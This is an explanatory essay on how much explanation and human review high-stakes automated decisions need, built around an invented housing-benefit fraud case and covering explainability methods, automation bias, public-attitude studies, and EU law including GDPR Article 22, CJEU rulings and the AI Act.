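# How much explanation and human review high-stakes automated decisions need

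## What explanation and human review are meant to do

Public bodies and companies use statistical models to help decide who gets a visa, a benefit, a loan or medical cover. A decision about a person is automated if a computer system makes it, or if the system's output largely settles it even though an official signs it. Laws and agency policies usually attach two safeguards to such decisions. One is explanation, an account of how the system reached its output or of why the decision is right. The other is human review, in which a person checks the output and can change it.

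Long before computers, administrative law (the law on how public bodies make decisions) required officials to give reasons and allowed people to appeal. Models make explanation and human review harder to provide, because a model's score comes without a reason and the official who signs the letter may have contributed nothing to the decision.

### A benefit claim from data to letter

In an invented case, Ana Ruiz cleans offices part time and claims housing benefit. She reports earning 900 euros a month, which is under the benefit's limit of 1,200. The agency's computer adds data from other records, including her pay according to the tax office, her past addresses, her bank account and her earlier claims. The tax record shows 2,700 euros for March because her employer had fallen two months behind on wages and paid three months at once. The benefit rules count wages in the month the claimant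 earned them, so Ana qualifies.

A model uses these data to give each new claim a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of fraud. The agency built the model from several years of claims that investigators had marked honest or fraudulent. The system flags claims that score above 0.70 as probable fraud, and Ana's claim scores 0.82.

Had the agency used a short list of weights that an official could add up on paper, it would have an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how its inputs produce its output. Its actual model combines several hundred decision trees, and the vendor keeps the details secret. Either fact is enough to make it an opaque model, whose workings a person cannot follow directly. The agency therefore runs a second program to get a post-hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method makes afterwards. This program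 produces a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the score:

| Input | Contribution to Ana's score |
|---|---|
| Average score of all claims | 0.15 |
| Earnings on the form and in the tax record differ | +0.38 |
| Two changes of address in a year | +0.21 |
| Bank account shared with another claimant | +0.14 |
| Earlier claims, all honest | −0.06 |
| Total | 0.82 |

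Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, do the same calculation for a refused loan. The program could also have given Ana a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to differ in the case for the decision to change. It might be that the score would have stayed below 0.70 if the tax record for March had matched the form.

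The flag goes to a reviewer, an official who checks the model's output in an individual case and can change the result. He sees the score and the three largest contributions, and he must press "confirm" or "release" before anything happens to the claim. This makes the system human-in-the-loop, meaning that a reviewer must act on each case before the decision takes effect. He has forty flags to clear before he goes home, and he confirms Ana's. If he does so because 0.82 looks high and the computer is usually right, he shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. To measure its reviewers' performance, an agency would need their catch rate, the share of wrong model outputs that they correct, and their false override rate, the share of correct outputs that they change to wrong ones.

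A week later Ana, the affected person, receives a letter from the agency refusing her claim because of "inconsistencies in the information held" and giving her a month to appeal. The letter does not mention a model or March.

### Causes of a score and reasons for a decision

Ana could ask about the system or about her own claim. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology*, a 2023 paper on explainable AI (XAI), calls the two answers global and local explanations, which are the usual terms. A global explanation describes how the system works as a whole, much as the leaflet in a box of medicine lists ingredients, doses and side effects. A local explanation accounts for one output. The two can differ on which factor matters most. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of a credit model that puts half its weight on income overall,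 although credit history decides one applicant's case. A global explanation of the fraud model would not show Ana why she scored 0.82, and her attribution table cannot show whether the model flags people who move house often at twice the rate of everyone else.

A more important distinction is between the causes of a score and the reasons that justify a decision. The attribution table lists causes, none of which is a ground for refusing benefit. If the table is read as a plain sum, the score without the two changes of address would have been 0.61, and the claim would not have been flagged. Moving house therefore contributed to the refusal, although no rule allows the agency to refuse people for that. A statement of reasons would instead give the facts and rules that justify the decision. Ana's would be short: the benefit is closed to anyone earning more than 1,200 euros a month, the tax office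 has her earning 2,700 in March, and her claim is therefore refused. Those reasons are mistaken, and Ana could rebut them with one payslip. She has no comparable answer to "inconsistencies in the information held" or to a score of 0.82.

According to *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025), public bodies have a duty to state their legal grounds and the relevant facts so that citizens can understand a decision and contest it. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how somebody arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (what supports it). People expect a judge to give the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not a description of her brain activity. Górski wants the same from a bank that refuses credit.

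Courts also consider when an agency gave its reasons. According to the summary of American case law in *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), judges assess an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones. The EU's Court of Justice treats missing or inadequate reasons as a defect even if the decision was correct. Under both approaches, an agency errs if it lets a score decide a claim and looks for a supporting rule only after someone complains.

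Górski's case against technical explanation is persuasive for the letter to the applicant but weaker as a general rule. Suppose the agency investigates everyone the model flags and, if it looks hard enough, finds some irregularity in most files. Each refusal would then come with a proper statement of reasons, but none would include the fact that people who move often are the ones being investigated. To find that out, somebody has to examine what causes the model to flag people. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) argues that affected people also want to know why the system is right to do what it does. For Ana, that would include why the agency scores claimants for fraud at all.

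### Who wants an explanation, and for what

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) lists three purposes an explanation can serve for the affected person: understanding the decision, contesting it, and changing their behaviour to get a better result next time. Participants in the study reported in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) gave much the same reasons for wanting explanations. They mentioned spotting wrong data, preparing an appeal and learning how to raise a credit score, and they also wanted explanations to expose discrimination. Some saw no need for an explanation when the reason for a decision was obvious.

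*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) points out that contesting a decision and changing one's behaviour start from opposite assumptions. A person who contests a decision thinks it may be wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it, while a person who seeks what the technical literature calls recourse accepts the decision and asks what to do differently. An explanation that suits one can be useless for the other. For example, "Stay at the same address for a year" is sound advice for getting under the fraud threshold, but it doesn't help a woman whose only problem is a misread payment.

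Other people need explanations too, and they need different ones.

| Who asks | What for | What would help with the benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | To understand the refusal, contest it, or act differently next time | The income rule, the March figure and its source |
| Reviewer | To correct a wrong output before it takes effect | The records behind the flag, and the kinds of claim the model often gets wrong |
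| Auditor or regulator | To find faults that run through many cases | Scores and outcomes for thousands of claims, by group |
| Court or tribunal | To judge whether the decision was lawful | The reasons given at the time, with the evidence for them |
| Developer | To repair or improve the model | Technical detail on inputs, weights and errors |

These readers differ in available time as much as in expertise. *Meaningful XAI* notes that a reviewer has to choose a course of action quickly, so extra information can make an explanation worse, while somebody preparing a challenge can study it for longer. The readers also have what *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) calls "partially competing interests". The agency will worry that a detailed account of the fraud model teaches people how to evade it, and the vendor will want to protect its product. Most explanation methods began as tools for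 developers. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed such explanations of a credit decision to legal experts, who found them hard to understand and lacking in information. The experts judged them largely by whether they would help a person exercise legal rights. That is a sensible test, though the study was small, with nine questionnaires and six interviews.

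*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) leaves open whether an explanation that helps someone decide to appeal is also enough for the appeal itself. Individual appeals also have limited reach. If back pay triggers a fraud flag for two thousand claimants and one of them wins an appeal, the others are no better off unless someone goes looking for them. For this reason, Kolářová and Schmude put the main responsibility for checking automated decision systems on institutions.

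### Three jobs for a person

"Human oversight" can refer to at least three jobs.

- **Approving each case.** Ana's reviewer does this. Nothing happens to a claim until he acts.
- **Monitoring and stepping in.** A supervisor watches the system run and can stop it, for instance when flags jump from forty a day to four hundred after the tax office changes its file format. Engineers call this a human on the loop. Individual claims go through without her unless she intervenes.
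- **Setting rules and auditing results.** A board chooses the 0.70 threshold, decides which records the model may use, and re-examines a sample of finished claims every quarter.

Only the reviewer would have looked at Ana's file, but the board could have protected her and everyone in her position by having the computer spread back pay over the months in which people earned it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers oversight most important while the system runs, because a person can still act before the output takes effect. It warns that checking a sample of decisions afterwards comes too late for those already harmed and may miss errors in cases outside the sample. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) instead emphasizes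 steps before deployment, proposing that an agency justify in writing its use of an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, with evidence that any human check works, and win public approval.

Review before a decision also differs from appeal after it. The reviewer works from the file, and unless he phones someone, he has little information beyond the model's inputs. Ana can't help him because she doesn't know he is reviewing her case. On appeal she can produce the payslip, but by then her rent is overdue. An appeal also protects only people who open the letter, understand it and have the energy to contest the decision.

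An agency that involves a person in automated decisions should be able to say what that person is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles a person might have and finds that policymakers rarely say which they intend. The roles include correcting errors, taking over when the system breaks down, giving reasons, showing respect for the person concerned, taking the blame, and slowing the process down. Several of these have nothing to do with accuracy. A reviewer who is there to take the blame only has to sign off on decisions, but one who is there to correct errors needs time, records and the authority to reject them.

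### Trading one safeguard for the other

Agencies and vendors often offer human review in place of explanation, reasoning that nobody needs to explain the model if a human makes the decision. The law gives this some support. The special duties to explain automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, apply mainly where no human is meaningfully involved. In *Loomis*, a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although its maker kept the method secret. On Górski's reading, courts could accept the secrecy because the decision had a separate rationale. The court described the program as "merely one tool available to a court" (quoted in Crootof and colleagues).

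The argument holds when the human actually makes the decision. An official who opens Ana's file, checks her pay against the rule and reaches his own view can give reasons that don't depend on the score. Górski compares him to a judge who hears an expert witness. The judge may well follow the expert, but her judgment cannot simply say that an expert testified.

Human review fails when the official defers to the number. The EDPS rejects the assumption that human supervision means a decision is not automated, since a person who accepts an output because a machine produced it has in effect left the decision to the machine. Crootof and colleagues call any reasons the official then writes down "little more than a post hoc rationalization". Ana would have neither an explanation of the model nor a real review. Green read 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that,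 generally, the promise of a human check makes flawed systems look acceptable and shifts the blame for their errors onto junior staff.

An agency can also offer explanation in place of human review, by publishing its model in full and arguing that nobody needs to approve each case. This is reasonable for a pension that starts at a fixed age. It would not have been enough for Ana, because a published formula would still have wrongly counted 2,700 euros as a month's pay.

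Anyone who sets up such a system therefore has to decide who needs an explanation of the decision and how much they need. They have to decide separately whether a person must review the decision before it takes effect, in conditions where that person would notice a mistake like the one about March.

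## Which features of a decision set the explanation it needs

Explaining every automated decision in full would cost a public body money, slow its decisions and sometimes expose other people's data. Most writers on the subject therefore want the amount of explanation to depend on the decision. The usual measure is how much harm a wrong decision can do, but it misleads an agency that uses no other.

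### What an explanation costs

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, set out a method in three steps. An organisation starts with the context: who will read the explanation, what harm the system could cause, what the law requires, and whether users or safety certifiers would accept the system without one. It then checks which technical methods could supply an explanation. Finally it decides how much to explain, about the system as a whole and about single outputs, by comparing the benefit to society with the cost. The method counts seven kinds of cost:

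- designing the explanation, because no one method suits every system
- losing accuracy, if the organisation gives up a better model because it cannot explain it
- recording each decision and storing the records
- revealing trade secrets
- undermining other aims, as when an explanation teaches fraudsters how to avoid detection
- losing freedom later, since people will expect the decision-maker to follow the same reason next time
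- delaying new products

Requiring explanations can have large drawbacks. Beaudouin and colleagues cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of world GDP and that the authorities seize less than 1% of the money. Banks say they don't use better detection models partly because those models are hard to explain, though researchers dispute how often opaque models are more accurate. Keeping the records needed for an explanation can also conflict with privacy. Automated passport gates in Europe should generally not store personal data, including the reason a face failed to match. As a result, nobody can tell a rejected traveller what went wrong, and testers will struggle to find out whether the gates fail more often for people with darker skin.

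Loss of freedom is an odd objection to making a public body explain its decisions, because limiting that freedom is much of the point of giving reasons. If the benefit agency tells Ana Ruiz that it counts wages in the month she earned them, it has to treat the next claimant the same way.

Few of these costs have a monetary value, so Beaudouin and colleagues suggest scoring each cost and benefit as low, medium or high. They expect the benefits to rise with the potential harm. Scoring at least forces an agency to write down its assumptions. But the agency pays for the explanation while claimants get most of the benefit, so an agency that does its own scoring has a motive to score the costs as high. Beaudouin and colleagues argue for regulation on similar grounds, because the buyers and suppliers of such systems often ignore the harm to everyone else.

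In 2020, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published more practical advice. Their guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025. Its second part, *Explaining AI in practice*, describes the guidance as good practice rather than a statutory code. An organisation that follows it nearly always prepares the rationale for a decision and the name of whoever is responsible. What else it prepares depends on the sector, the use and the likely impact.

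The chapter *Select priority explanations by considering the domain, use case and impact* gives two examples. A company that uses a model to filter job applications should explain what it has done about fairness, because the model may have learned from past hiring to prefer men. A hospital that uses a model to look for cancer in scans should explain safety and performance, because the model may fail without warning on an unfamiliar image. A luxury retailer that sorts customer complaints needs to explain far less than a critical care unit that sorts patients. Another chapter, *What are the contextual factors?*, adds the type of data, the urgency and the audience, but says there is "no hard and fast rule" for weighing impact.

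This improves on a single scale from light to detailed, because the cancer patient and the rejected applicant may both need a lot of explanation, but about different things.

### A stroke scan and a benefit refusal

How much explanation a person needs depends on whether they can use it to correct a mistake, as well as on how severe the mistake would be. Consider a man who arrives at hospital unable to move his right arm. A model reads his brain scan and reports a clot. If the model is wrong and he is bleeding, the drug that dissolves clots may kill him. If the agency wrongly refuses Ana, she loses some months of rent and possibly her home. If severity alone set the level, the hospital would owe him a longer explanation than the agency owes her. But he could do little with one, because he has only minutes, can't read a scan, and knows nothing about his own brain that would correct the model.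 Ana could use an explanation because she has a payslip that may show the refusal was wrong.

Severe consequences still justify more effort to get the decision right, but explaining the decision is only one way to use that effort. Testing the model on ten thousand old scans may save more lives than explaining each new scan to the patient. Other features of the decision help determine where the effort should go.

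Whether anyone can undo a decision affects when an explanation is needed more than how long it should be. An explanation of a fatal injection is useful at the inquest, but it can help the patient only if it reaches the doctor before the injection. The agency can reverse its decision to refuse Ana, so an explanation to her is useful because it can lead to a correction. But the correction has to come before her landlord evicts her, because back payment won't return the flat.

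The explanation a decision needs also depends on whether anyone can later find out if the decision was right. The hospital can check its model's results against follow-up scans and the patient's recovery, which don't depend on the model, so it can count errors and publish a meaningful error rate. A fraud model's results are much harder to check. If the agency refuses Ana's claim and she doesn't appeal, nobody establishes that she was honest, and the claim may go into the next set of training data as a fraud. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, notes that accuracy is hard to determine in social settings, in large part because acting on a model's output changes the situation. When outcomes don't reveal errors, someone has to examine the reasoning to find them.

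In its guidance, the ICO considers whether the affected person can act on the explanation. If a bank refuses a customer a loan because of her spending, she can change how she spends. A patient can't change his genes, so the ICO expects him to care more about what the diagnosis means and whether the system is reliable. This test is a fair guide to advice on doing better next time, but it works poorly for disputes. If a laboratory swaps two blood samples, for example, the patient has good reason to contest the result even though he can't change the data it rests on. Beaudouin and colleagues make a similar exception for discrimination. A woman would want to know that she would have got the loan if she were a man, even though she can't act on that information.

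When a decision allocates something scarce, the people who go without also need an explanation. If a hospital gives a kidney to one patient, others on the list will ask why they ranked lower. Their own files don't show this, so they need to see the ranking rule. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from the Covid-19 pandemic in which administrators came ahead of frontline health workers for vaccination. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm". It was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand, so anyone with a copy could have seen that the excuse was false.

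Finally, the explanation a decision needs depends on whether the state makes it. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a grocery shop, which doesn't have to explain why it stopped selling a brand of potato chips because customers can shop elsewhere. Ana has no second housing benefit agency to try. A private firm comes closer to the state's position when it dominates a market or when people depend on it. In a 2017 case about the scores that Houston's school district used to rank teachers, a US federal court held that teachers needed enough information to recalculate their scores and find mistakes. Without it, the scores remained a "mysterious 'black box', impervious to challenge". This standard demands far more than a summary of the main factors, and the court based it on the teachers' right to due process, without comparing costs and benefits.

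### Whether proven accuracy is enough

Some philosophers think the stroke patient needs no explanation as long as the model works. Buijsman reviews their arguments before answering them. London (2019) points out that doctors have often used treatments without a theory of why they work, and asks why models should meet a higher standard. Buijsman quotes the warning that putting explanation ahead of accuracy "can result in harms to patients whose diseases go undiagnosed". Durán and Jongsma (2021) add that a good test score isn't enough to show that a model is reliable. A program that rated people's criminality from their faces might do well on a test and still fail their standard, because experts know that faces don't reveal criminality. Krishnan (2020) argues that even detecting discrimination doesn't require explaining the model, since an auditor can compare outcomes between groups.

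London limits his claim to fields where people don't know the underlying causes, including many areas of medicine. Housing benefit is not such a field, because the agency's own rules set the conditions for getting it. If the agency refuses Ana because of a reliable score, it is ignoring a rule it could apply.

In his main reply, Buijsman accepts that outcomes are what count, but argues that a decision can be less accurate than the model behind it because an official usually makes the final call. In one experiment he cites, by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own. With advice from a model that was right 86% of the time, they were right 53.9% of the time, mostly because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the model. In other studies, people made the opposite mistake and followed bad advice.

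The reply succeeds only if explanations fix this problem, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Buijsman concedes that feature attributions and counterfactual explanations have made little or no difference to how well people use a model's output. He relies on a few studies in which over-reliance fell when researchers designed the explanation around the task, so that people could check the output with less effort. The argument therefore supports only explanations that make checking easier, which are a small share of those on offer.

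His other reply is that systems improve when people contest them. An affected person who accepts the facts but disputes the reasoning needs to know what it was. The agency also benefits, because if it learns from Ana's appeal that the model handles back pay incorrectly, it can correct the fault for everyone.

Vredenburgh (2022) argues from what institutions owe people, whatever the error rate. As Buijsman reports her view, people have a right to informed self-advocacy, which means they must be able to navigate a system of rules to pursue their own goals and hold somebody to account for mistakes and unfairness. Better accuracy would leave Ana with fewer mistakes to complain about, but it would not help her plan around the rules, for instance when deciding whether to accept an extra shift.

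These replies don't rule out opaque models. Buijsman grants that if an opaque system still produces better results than an explainable one, despite the trouble it causes officials, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it. He wants people to be able to explain the final decision, and would keep opaque models out of roles where their output is effectively the decision. Robbins (2019), whom he lists among the defenders of explanation, also focuses on the decision. This is easy to arrange for the stroke patient, because the model marks an area of the scan and the doctor looks there and makes the diagnosis. The benefit agency could use its model to choose which files to open and then decide each claim on the income rule, though it would still have to explain how it chose the files.

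### What people choose when they must give something up

In February 2019, while the guidance was in preparation, the ICO and others asked two citizens' juries to weigh accuracy against explanation. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on the juries, which were held in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members who roughly matched the population of England. Over five days the jurors heard expert witnesses and discussed four uses of AI: diagnosing a stroke, matching donor kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and dealing with offenders according to their risk of reoffending. For each use they chose between three systems, with the more accurate systems giving less explanation.

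| System | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | 0 (0%) | 1 (3%) | 7 (19%) | 15 (42%) |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | 5 (14%) | 2 (6%) | 20 (56%) | 13 (36%) |
| No explanation, more accurate than an expert | 31 (86%) | 33 (92%) | 9 (25%) | 8 (22%) |

The jurors' reasons match several of the features above. In the stroke case, they saw lives at risk and thought that patients rarely ask how a doctor reached the diagnosis. In recruitment, they doubted that there was a single best candidate to identify, and wanted applicants to learn something for next time. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and wanted an offender to have specific things to work on. Severity can't explain the pattern, since a criminal justice decision may take away someone's liberty and most jurors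 still gave up accuracy there.

The kidney vote is less convincing than it looks. One group said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won", but that describes only the patient who gets the kidney. A patient who has waited three years and watched others go ahead might vote differently. One juror did point out that the data would favour people who were already healthier.

Some of the gap between health and the other cases may also come from the study's design. The health witnesses included a kidney patient and a stroke support worker, who spoke for those affected, while the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were users of such systems or experts. The organisers also set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, whether or not real systems perform at those levels. The two juries disagreed on recruitment, with Manchester splitting evenly between the three systems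 and 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors choosing the middle one.

Nussberger and colleagues asked similar questions of far more people (2,475 across seven studies), but without the five days of discussion. When people were asked only how important an explanation was, they rated it as more important as the stakes rose. On a five-point scale, the median answer was 5 for parole decisions and 2 for organising photographs. Whether the system decided or only advised a person made no clear difference. To separate stakes from scarcity, the researchers varied both within the same five settings, such as allocating vaccines or seats for standby passengers. Both increased the demand for explanation, but stakes had a larger standardised effect (0.33) than scarcity (0.19).

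Two further studies had participants move a slider between an accurate system without explanations and an explainable system without accuracy. On average they favored accuracy, and more so when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made them want explanations. These results are weak grounds for agency policy. The preference was mild, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. In the larger study, with 1,344 Americans who each saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, the effect of high stakes was tiny (0.06), and the effect of scarcity was smaller still. The ends of the slider were "completely accurate" and "not at all accurate", and few people would want explanations from a system that is never right. The instructions also defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which the researchers acknowledge may have made accuracy more attractive.

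People have less reason to give up an explanation when the systems they are choosing between are equally accurate. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, offered 150 Americans three equally accurate systems: one that hid its reasoning, one that explained reasoning unlike a person's, and one that explained reasoning like a thoughtful person's. A clear majority chose the human-like system in 5 of 16 areas, including bail and the allocation of medical resources. The jurors therefore seem to have preferred an unexplained kidney system for the sake of better matches, so an agency that can't show better results can't use their preference to justify leaving its own decisions unexplained.

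All of these studies average the views of people who mostly will never face the decision. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, compared people who claim welfare benefits with people who don't. They asked about speed rather than explanation, specifically how many more wrongful rejections people would accept from an AI system that decides some weeks sooner than a public servant. On average, Americans would give up 2.4 percentage points of accuracy to save a week, and British participants would give up 5. Claimants were less willing to use the AI in both countries, by nearly 6 points on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, where they earned money for guessing correctly. British claimants guessed non-claimants' views almost exactly.

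These gaps are small, but they matter for cost-benefit scoring. A panel of officials and well-meaning citizens may well misjudge the value of an explanation to claimants and not notice. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed another benefit, didn't measurably improve the guesses. Telling British participants that claimants could seek redress didn't change the trade-off they accepted, so an agency can't assume that a right of appeal makes extra errors tolerable.

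Preferences also seem to vary among high-stakes decisions. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, gave each of 777 Americans one of four cases: a prison sentence, a mortgage, a job application or a medical insurance premium. Participants found human decisions more acceptable than automated ones in all but the insurance case. For jobs, 76% rated a human decision acceptable and 44% an automated one. Participants then weighed fairness, privacy, security and accuracy against each other. When fairness threatened the privacy of the people in the training data, most chose fairness for prison and jobs, and privacy for mortgages and insurance.

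Participants favored accuracy over fairness in every case. Even in the prison case, 80% preferred a more accurate system with moderate or strong bias. But the bias in that question was a preference for brunettes, and people might answer differently about race. Participants weren't asked to weigh explanation against other features, though some brought it up themselves. One argued that a person who can't see the reason for a risk score will find it hard to appeal.

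An agency can learn from surveys like these that its own sense of a fair exchange is unusual, but it can't use them to determine what it owes a particular claimant. Even if most people favor accuracy, Ana still has an interest in learning about the March figure.

### Matching the explanation to the decision

Canada's federal government grades its explanation duties by a decision's impact, and an agency elsewhere could begin the same way. It should then ask what the affected person could do with an explanation. If she holds facts that could overturn the result, or has no other provider to turn to, she needs the specific grounds. If she can do little and the organisation can measure its errors, most of the effort should go into testing, and the detail should go to the professional in charge. Scarcity calls for a published rule as well as an individual answer. Four decisions that are all serious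 come out differently:

| Feature | Stroke scan | Kidney allocation | Loan refusal | Benefit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | Death or disability | Death or years of waiting | Lost home or business | Debt, eviction |
| Can anyone undo it? | Often not | No, once surgeons transplant the kidney | Usually, by a new application | Yes, if the appeal comes in time |
| Do errors show up later? | Mostly | Only for patients who got a kidney | Only for loans the bank made | Rarely without an appeal |
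| Can the person act on the answer? | Hardly | By correcting the record | Yes | Yes, with evidence |
| Is the resource scarce? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Is the state exercising power? | No | Often, through a public health service | No | Yes |
| **Explanation to the affected person** | **Brief:** the finding, how reliable the model is, who is responsible | **Moderate:** the ranking rule and the patient's own data | **Moderate:** the main reasons, the data, what would change the result | **Full:** the rule, the facts and their source, how to dispute them |

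## The minimum the law sets for explanation and human involvement

An agency that has worked out how much explanation its claimants need must still check what the law requires, because some legal duties apply however burdensome they are. Some apply only when no person is meaningfully involved in the decision, while others apply whenever a model contributes to it. A reviewer pressed "confirm" on Ana Ruiz's claim, so her rights depend largely on which of these two conditions the law sets.

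### The GDPR's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The article describes a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, but the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in the SCHUFA case (CJEU, 2023) that it works as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

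The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need an authorising law, since a claimant isn't signing a contract and can hardly consent freely when refusing could leave them unable to pay their rent. Whichever exception applies, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

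The GDPR therefore doesn't require a human reviewer for every case. If an exception applies, the person affected can ask for one afterwards. Otherwise, the organisation has to involve someone before the decision takes effect, and that person must do enough that the decision is no longer solely automated.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate whether people will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It told her the score and described the method in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The German court that heard the dispute found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

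The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the refusal because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score worked.

Ana could similarly argue that if her reviewer confirms nearly every flag, the score is the real decision and his approval is a formality. The ruling helps her because the Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability. But the Court was concerned with a gap that arises when one company produces the score and another uses it, whereas Ana's agency has both the score and the file. The Court also set no figure for how often a client must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. It remains unsettled how much an official must do when he works for the organisation that runs the model.

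### What an explanation must contain under the GDPR

When Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The Court interpreted that phrase in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which then failed to explain the assessment properly.

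According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data the system used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm or a detailed account of every step isn't enough. The Court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

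A company can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny access when a trade secret is at risk.

Ana's letter, with its "inconsistencies in the information held", would fail this test, and so would a file containing several hundred decision trees. A short account of the March figure, its source and its effect on her score would come much closer to passing. The agency would still have to be careful with its attribution table, because a separate program produced it. If that program misdescribes the model, the agency is explaining a procedure it did not apply. The ruling doesn't endorse any technical method, so using a well-known one is not a defence in itself.

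The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would replace a prohibition that has limited exceptions. A recital explaining the change, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), describes fully automated decisions as allowed under specific conditions. It adds that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would mostly help lenders and insurers, since benefits agencies rarely rely on contracts.

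The change met early resistance from member states. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the first compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to omit the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the following day that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 and the Court's rulings on it still apply.

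### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to AI systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including those Annex III lists for uses such as hiring, credit scoring, migration and eligibility for public benefits. These duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and on the deployer, which uses it.

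Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design should also help them stay alert to automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also tell people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them. Except for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, neither article requires a person to approve each result.

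These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Older systems get more time:

- If a public authority's system is in service before December 2027, its provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
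- A private company's older system is exempt unless its design changes significantly after the start date.

A bank could therefore introduce a credit model in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties, as long as it didn't change the design. This gives banks a reason to keep an old model, even if a newer one would be easier to oversee.

Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

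Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so Ana could rely on it even if her reviewer had studied the file for an hour. She would learn that a model had flagged her, which her letter did not mention, and she should learn about the March figure because the refusal depended on it.

It is less clear whether she could use the right today. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that the rest of the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Read literally, that includes Article 86.

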